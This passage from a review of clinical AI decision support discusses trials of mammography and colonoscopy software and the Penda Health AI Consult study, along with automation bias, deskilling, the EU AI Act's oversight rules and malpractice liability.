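Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compiles the results that the MASAI team published in stages. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for women, because screening can detect slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Overlooking dangerous tumors would increase that number.

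Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, gave the final results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

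The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met this criterion. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues see a potential benefit in the results but say the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

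Sensitivity here is the number of cancers that radiologists found at screening, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If all the extra tumors would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses included overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an outcome.

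*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that only one randomized trial, in one country and with one AI system, has shown a rise in detection. The review covers work up to 2025, so its statement that interval-cancer results were still to come is out of date, but its call for a trial in a second health system still applies. The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. In a later comparison on past mammograms, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the two versions were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A newer version would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two readers, but it might not find many more of those that radiologists miss.

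In colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which this helped doctors find adenomas in more patients. In a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In one by Wang and colleagues with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra adenomas in the Repici trial were smaller than 10 millimeters, and few adenomas of that size become cancers. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed bowel cancer or died of it.

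Each of these tools performs a narrow task, and a radiologist or colonoscopist can check its result on the image or screen. Sánchez concludes that AI assistance has improved clinicians' performance in such detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The review found only one eligible trial of open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases. The review considered only studies of physicians, whereas the largest trials of a language model in everyday practice involved a different profession.

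### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. The officers treat everything from coughs in infants to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to ask. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work during the visit. It uses GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024.

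AI Consult runs automatically when the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends what she has written to the model, along with Kenyan guidelines and examples of good and bad practice. The model returns one of three colors. Green means no concern, yellow puts an optional comment behind a bell icon, and red opens a warning that she must read before continuing. A red warning might point out that a patient doesn't need the antibiotic she has prescribed. She can then change her plan or keep it.

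Much of this design addresses the problems that made MYCIN fail. Officers had to click a button to use Penda's previous version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried checking the record only as patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to them and found it awkward to change.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some to officers with the tool and some to officers without it. Penda had divided its officers between the two groups in a way equivalent to random assignment within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

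Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult, and treatment errors were 13% less common. Penda would have to use the tool in about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error, and in about 14 to prevent one treatment error. Those figures imply that the reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half. Their standard was strict enough that a weak follow-up plan could count as an error. When researchers phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

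OpenAI funded this study, supplied several of its authors and selected the reviewing physicians. The reviewers didn't know which group each case came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could bias their ratings. A more important weakness is that the reviewers saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts officers to write down missing information, so a fuller note could make the same care look better.

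The effect also depended on management. In the first month, officers with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as those without it. (The software ran silently for officers without the tool, so researchers could count the warnings they would have received.) The tool's effect grew after Penda appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach their colleagues and told officers how they ranked in resolving warnings. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that initially set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

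A randomized trial led by researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI followed almost immediately, from April to July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients and asked experts to judge whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

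Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The results differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman tended to do worse for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is fairer, and the AI group did better at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so Agweyu and colleagues report no significant difference. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

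The trial's findings about care are also mixed. Experts who read 2,000 of the records judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group, as in the first study. But several more objective measures showed no clear difference. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it, a gap that could be due to chance in groups this small. Officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to refer malnourished children to a nutritionist. Because the experts judged care from the records, some of the apparent improvement may reflect better note-taking.

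Agweyu and colleagues suggest several reasons why patients did not clearly benefit. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover anyway, so there were few failures to prevent. Penda already audited its care closely. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, and officers fully followed only about a fifth of 1,000 red warnings that experts reviewed. A trial would probably need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the average saving on antibiotics, and the reviewers found no serious harm from it.

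An average can also conceal large benefits for a few people. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed the sound "on any other day." One story can't show how often this happens, and a 14-day trial might find no difference for such a child even if the early diagnosis later saves his life. Njeri also contributed something the software did not have, the sound she heard through her stethoscope.

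The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A better model would give better advice, but patients would benefit little if officers still left much of it unused.

### What the trials leave open about software acting alone

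The main results cover a wide range of tools and designs.

| Tool | Design | Comparison | Effect on care | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program for abdominal pain | Before and after, 16,737 patients | Same centers before the program | Correct first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% | Deaths fell by 22% |
| Reminders and alerts | 122 trials, mostly randomized | Usual care | Recommended care rose by 5.8 points | Median gain of 0.3 points in 30 trials |
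| TREWS sepsis alert | Not randomized, 6,877 patients | Alerts that clinicians did not confirm within three hours | Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts | Risk of death 3.3 points lower after adjustment |
| Saudi sepsis screening | Randomized by ward, about 60,000 patients | Wards before the alert | Doctors ordered more lactate tests | Risk of death 15% lower after adjustment |
| Taiwanese heart-tracing alert | Randomized, 15,965 patients | No alert | More intensive care for high-risk patients | 3.6% died, compared with 4.3% |
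| MASAI mammography | Randomized, 105,934 women | Two radiologists | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000, compared with 5.0 | Interval cancers no more common; no data on deaths |
| Colonoscopy software | Two randomized trials, 1,743 patients | Colonoscopy without the software | Adenomas found in 9 to 14 more patients per 100 | No data on cancer or deaths |
| AI Consult, first study | Officers divided as if at random, 39,849 visits | Officers without the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
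| AI Consult, later trial | Randomized by officer, 9,691 patients | Officers without the tool | Better notes and plans; similar antibiotic use | No significant difference |

These results show that advisory software can improve care and, in a few large trials, save lives. They provide much less evidence about premise 4 of the advisory argument, that a clinician's review catches enough of the software's errors, because nearly all the trials compare clinicians with and without the software. To test premise 4, researchers would need a third group, in which the software acts without anyone reviewing each case.

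Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia come to harm under ordinary care, but only 80 of 1,000 do when doctors receive the software's recommendations, so the advice prevents 20 cases of harm. If the software had sent its orders straight to the pharmacy, 60 patients might have come to harm because doctors had been rejecting good recommendations, or 150 because doctors had been catching dangerous ones. A trial that compared only ordinary care and advice would give the same result in both cases.

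A disappointing trial is just as hard to interpret. If AI Consult failed to help patients because officers ignored sound advice, a system with more authority might have done better. But more authority would have changed nothing if the advice had little to offer patients who would recover anyway. Penda could not have tested this by adding a third group treated by AI Consult alone, because the software comments on an officer's plan and does not produce its own. A version that could treat patients alone would be a different product, whose errors nobody has measured.

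MASAI comes closest to testing delegation. The software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, without a clinician approving the choice for each woman. Liu and Liu's approach classifies each task separately, so this small decision belongs at A3 even though radiologists still made the diagnosis. The interval cancer rate was non-inferior within the trial's 20% margin. This is evidence against the strictest form of the advisory argument, which would forbid software to make any decision about a patient's care. But it doesn't show that the software could read mammograms alone, because a radiologist still looked at every one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that nobody has produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists.

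Hospitals can get some of the missing evidence by running software silently, without letting it act, as Penda did in its control group. This can be quite informative for diagnosis. A silent reading of a mammogram doesn't affect whether the woman has cancer, so researchers can compare it with what doctors later find, provided they also investigate women whom only the software flagged. A silent treatment recommendation is harder to judge, because the hospital never sees how the man with pneumonia would have done on the antibiotic the software recommended. Comparing him with patients who received that drug brings back confounding, so a trial of software that treats patients on its own would eventually have to let it treat some of them.

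## How well clinicians check the software's advice

When software recommends levofloxacin for the 68-year-old man with pneumonia, his doctor has to notice the recommendation, judge whether it suits him, and accept or reject it. According to premise 4 of the advisory argument, this check catches enough of the software's errors. Let e be the share of patients for whom the software is wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and r the share of correct recommendations that she replaces with something wrong. Her review gets more patients right than the software would alone only if:

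e·c > (1 − e)·r

If the software is wrong for 10 patients in 100 and a clinician corrects half of its errors, she gets five more patients right. To do better overall than the software alone, she must wrongly change fewer than five of the 90 correct recommendations, or 5.6%. This limit is lower when the software is more accurate. If the software is wrong for only one patient in 100 and she again corrects half of its errors, the limit is 0.5%. This calculation counts every error equally, so a hospital would also have to ask whether the errors she catches are more dangerous than the ones she adds.

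### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Drug alerts, which appear when a doctor orders a drug that may harm the patient, provide the longest record of how clinicians respond to software. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

An override can be the right decision, for example if the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers who checked a sample of the overrides against patients' charts judged 53% of that sample appropriate. These rates differ by kind of alert, as the table shows for two kinds. The last column is the share of alerts overridden multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

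| Alert | Overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Drug or dose is unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians dismissed allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, although most of the allergy warnings were unnecessary and most of the kidney warnings were sound. The man with pneumonia had a rash as a child and has poor kidney function. His doctor might rightly dismiss the allergy warning and then, out of habit, dismiss the kidney warning about his dose.

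Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in the same visit. Clinicians can be more discerning when the stakes are high. In intensive care, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

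Software can keep clinicians from dismissing good advice by making it hard to refuse. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that nearly blocked doctors from combining the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% under the usual arrangements. But the block also made bad advice harder to reject, and the researchers ended the trial early because it had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

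### Wrong advice that clinicians accept

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which a clinician follows wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

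The last column below applies the formula. Clinicians get more images right by reviewing the suggestions than by copying them only if the software's error rate is above r/(r + c).

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong | Error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
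| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

If the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, the very experienced group would get about 71% of the images right, barely more than the 70% they would get by copying every suggestion. The inexperienced group would get about 62%. Hospitals are unlikely to buy software with a 30% error rate, and with more accurate software, reviewing the suggestions would compare even less favorably with copying them.

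However, the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Sánchez points out that the system was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged radiologists to trust the later ones too much. A wrong grade may also be only one step away on the scale, so it does not always mean a missed cancer. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these readings with ones made without AI, so some of the 12 images might have been difficult anyway.

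A smaller study in 2026 did make that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 mammograms without help, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the readers used the tool.

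The readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked as suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. In one case, six of the ten readers marked a healthy breast for further tests when working alone, but only two did when using the tool, even though it had put three marks on the images. The highest score it gave any of these marks was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

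This difference matters for premise 4 because a mark shows the radiologist where to check, but to find a cancer the software missed, she must search the whole image as carefully as if she had no software. Chen's team suggests that manufacturers set their tools to miss as little as possible. But images with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 for images with none, so a tool that marks more could also slow radiologists down. The size of the effect in a real clinic remains uncertain, because the test had only ten readers and two-thirds of its images showed cancer, compared with well under one in a hundred in ordinary screening.

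### Explanations that do not expose the error

People often propose having the software explain its advice, so that clinicians can see when the reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. According to The Hospitalist, participants in 13 states each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure that might be caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were chest X-rays with shading over the areas that had influenced the model.

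Some of the models were deliberately biased. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarizes the results. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline of 73%, while biased predictions alone lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

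The explanations failed partly because interpreting them takes skill. A clinician who sees shading over a rib has to know that the rib is irrelevant to pneumonia and conclude that the model is unreliable, rather than assume it has found something she missed. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be biased in this way. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, so review is weakest where the software's reasoning is most complicated.

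### Doctors trained to distrust a chatbot

Language models write their explanations in fluent prose, so training might help doctors more than shaded images do. In the summer of 2025, a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

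Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three cases with altered advice, physicians lost about 28 points on each. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not protect these doctors from bad advice, although the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between good and bad advice, and the trial did not measure the harm of bad advice compared with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a separate simulation with 223 health professionals that did measure unaided decisions. Correct advice made a correct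 decision far more likely, while incorrect advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without advice.

All these experiments used written cases or old images, with no patient to examine and no consequences. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors copied from the chatbot. Some patients used it before they saw a specialist. The researchers then used a computer to try to identify those patients from the doctors' notes, and the results were little better than guessing. The two groups' notes also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

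This is reassuring, but doctors would have written the same notes whether they ignored the chatbot or read its output and thought for themselves. Because the patients were real, the researchers also did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

### When the software does better than the doctor using it

Premise 4 compares a clinician's review with software acting alone, and a few trials have measured both. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, alongside their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points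 higher than the physicians without it.

Automation bias cannot explain this result. If the physicians had copied the model's answers, they would have scored about as well as the model. They must have overlooked or rejected many of its correct suggestions, or asked it questions that produced worse answers.

The model had advantages that it would not have in a hospital. Someone had already examined each patient, selected the relevant facts and written them down clearly, and the researchers had developed a good prompt. The model's lead over the physicians was also uncertain because there were so few cases, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warned against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

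Their next trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered management decisions, such as whether to start a blood thinner and how to discuss it with the patient. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that the information arrived in sequence. This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. The assisted physicians' scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, so reviewing the model's advice did not measurably raise or lower accuracy in this trial.

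Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

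This fits the formula, since a person who is less accurate than the software will usually introduce more errors than she corrects. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and software has become more accurate since, so more tasks now fall into the second category. But a doctor at the bedside may still have information that the software lacks, such as the sound of crackling lungs or a story about a torn tendon. An experiment that gives both the same written case leaves out this information, which is her best reason for disagreeing with the software.

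### Whether clinicians keep the skill to disagree

A clinician can check software only while she can do the task herself. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) lists "de-skilling," the gradual loss of unused skills, among the risks of AI support. The best-known evidence of de-skilling comes from colonoscopy, where, as described earlier, software that marks suspicious spots helps doctors find more adenomas.

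Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies performed without it. Four Polish centers introduced AI at the end of 2021 for a trial, after which doctors performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were highly experienced.

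Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when working without the software. The comparison was also not randomized, and other things changed at the same centers. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also less than the 28.4% before it was introduced. Since such software usually increases detection, this drop may be due to rushed examinations or to fewer adenomas among the later patients.

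The study is therefore a reason to investigate deskilling, but it does not prove that deskilling occurred. A better test would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI and then have all of them work unaided. The evidence about trainees is even weaker. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who rely on a chatbot for answers may not learn to list possible diagnoses and revise them, but the papers it cites for this are largely viewpoints and surveys. Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced doctors, because they could fail to learn a skill that experienced doctors already have.

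If deskilling is real, it weakens premise 4 over time. A trial in a tool's first year would test reviewers who trained without the tool, but the hospital would later rely on reviewers who trained with it.

### The case against finished conclusions

Clinicians may check the software's advice badly because developers give them the wrong thing to check. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, argue that "decision support" is usually a misnomer because most of these tools present a ready-made conclusion that competes with the doctor's own judgment. She can accept or reject the conclusion, which may come with an explanation, but the tool doesn't help her think through the case.

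Most diagnostic errors have been traced to faulty reasoning under pressure rather than ignorance. Two especially common faults are anchoring, which means sticking to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering everything necessary. A finished answer from a computer can encourage both.

Sokol and colleagues add that a finished prediction often doesn't reflect how the patient is changing. Two patients may have identical measurements at noon, even though one is on the way to intensive care and the other is almost ready to go home. Software that uses only the noon values gives both the same score. A doctor's job is to manage how a patient's condition develops, and she can learn little about that from such a score.

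Their alternative is software that supports particular steps in the doctor's reasoning:

- Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick judgment and makes the doctor consider what she may have overlooked. Before she orders levofloxacin for the man with pneumonia, the software might ask which finding argues against pneumonia, and so draw her attention to his swollen ankles.
- Belief updating starts from how common each disease is and adds the evidence piece by piece. The doctor revises her estimate after each result instead of making one decision at the end.
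- Mental simulation projects several possible courses for the patient. If a test result is missing, the software shows what would follow from each value it might have, instead of filling in a guess.

This would make the doctor's review part of her own reasoning rather than a judgment of someone else's. But Sokol and colleagues outline an idea from psychology and do not report a trial of a working tool. Mental simulation also requires reliable knowledge of treatment effects, which hospital records alone cannot supply. A doctor might trust a vivid but wrong projection as readily as a wrong diagnosis.

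Sokol and colleagues accept automation for structured tasks in stable settings, where a single best answer exists and conditions do not change unexpectedly. They also note the irony that developers introduce software to make up for human failings and then rely on the same fallible humans to correct it.

### Designs that make review work better

Some designs aim to make people check an AI's advice more carefully. In a study outside medicine, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing, such as making people decide before they could see the AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so busy doctors may be reluctant to use such designs.

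In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that doctors could discuss cases with. The doctor and the model each analyze the case. The software then lists where the two analyses agree and disagree, critiques every proposed diagnosis, and prompts the doctor to discuss the results. Seventy doctors worked on the cases from Goh and colleagues' first trial. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other group answered first.

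| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gain over conventional resources was much larger than the two-point gain in the earlier trial, even though the model alone performed about equally well in both. This suggests that the design helped. However, the comparison slightly favors the design because the 75% came from the second group's own first answers, and some of their improvement may have come from looking at each case again.

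In the trial's group that answered first, the AI's advice raised doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12 (about 8%). Moving doctors further from the right answer is a real drawback, though 11 of the 12 scores fell by only one point.

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did slightly better in this study, although psychology would predict that they would anchor on it. This was presumably because the model was usually right and the researchers had not planted any errors. A less expected problem was that the model anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, but only 3% of the time when the model went first. Agreement is weak confirmation if one answer was based on the other, so a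 hospital that wants an independent second opinion has to keep the doctor's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light rating and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

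The warning worked, but it was based on the average of ratings from three other language models. In effect, software did part of the checking and showed the doctor where to concentrate. That may be sensible, but people who argue for keeping software advisory cannot count all of the gain as evidence for human review. The light would also stay green if all the models made the same error.

Other designs offer information instead of a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians prototypes for treating sepsis that showed cues, such as an unusual feature of the case or what other doctors had done for similar patients. In one prototype, the doctor picked a treatment plan and saw the estimated risk that the patient would need a second drug to support blood pressure. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and some cues helped them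 resolve a contradiction, for example, while others brought up an alternative. They valued cues that gave them new information. The study explains how such information affects a doctor's reasoning, but it was not designed to test whether patients would do better.

Dratsch suggested simpler measures, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Software could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could teach users how the system reaches its outputs and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Making users feel accountable depends partly on the law.

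### What European law asks of the reviewer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI in medical devices that need an independent body's assessment before sale. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

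- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output in a particular case;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the organization using the system to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would not comply if it assigned the task to a junior doctor who had no time to read the output and no authority to reject it.

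The Act does not require a clinician to approve every output. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but it has no such rule for medicine. Software at level A3 in Liu and Liu's scheme could therefore satisfy Article 14 if a person could monitor it and step in, whereas the independent-review criterion in the US Cures Act applies only to software that makes recommendations. The duty to remain "aware" of automation bias is also modest. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and many still followed the wrong advice.

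These duties are due to begin for medical devices on August 2, 2028. The original date was in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Article 14 governs the system's design and does not settle who pays if a patient is harmed. In most American malpractice cases, the court asks whether the doctor gave the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given in the same situation. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out what this standard implies for a doctor who receives AI advice.

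| AI advice | Doctor's action | If the patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Follows it | Probably not liable |
| Standard care | Rejects it and departs from standard care | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Follows it | Probably liable |
| Unusual care | Rejects it and gives standard care | Probably not liable |

On this analysis, the doctor faces the least legal risk if she gives standard care whatever the software recommends. If the software correctly found that the man with pneumonia needed an unusual dose, she would take a legal risk by prescribing it. The law could discourage her from accepting the advice that adds most to what she already knows. The standard of care may change as more doctors use AI, and a court might eventually ask why she had not followed a tool that her colleagues relied on.

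Jurors may also see such cases differently from lawyers. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge them. Accepting advice to give standard care protected the doctor, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect her in the same way. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% found against the radiologist when AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when AI had found it. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to follow the software even when she thinks it is wrong, since each rejection leaves a record that a lawyer can use against her.

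Ethicists disagree about when a doctor ought to defer to AI. Funer and Wiesing hold that doctors have freedom of judgment only because it serves patients. They argue that a doctor has no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions, but that she may, and sometimes must, reject a particular recommendation if she has reasons to think it is not best for her patient. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) argue against deferring to AI at all. They say AI should remain one of the doctor's tools because learning systems find correlations, while medicine also seeks causes. That distinction matters for research and for explaining a decision to a patient but, given Funer and Wiesing's argument, it is a weaker reason to override a tool that has proved more accurate.

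Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, note that a machine's recommendation can effectively determine the outcome while a person only nominally approves it, so responsibility for an error is disputed. A doctor who has ten seconds to review each order has little real control, but her signature makes her the obvious person to sue. American courts have often held that drug and device manufacturers meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, which also tends to direct patients' claims at her.

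European law is moving some of that burden to manufacturers. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, and a manufacturer may argue that the doctor should have caught the error.

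## Medical software that already acts without a clinician's approval

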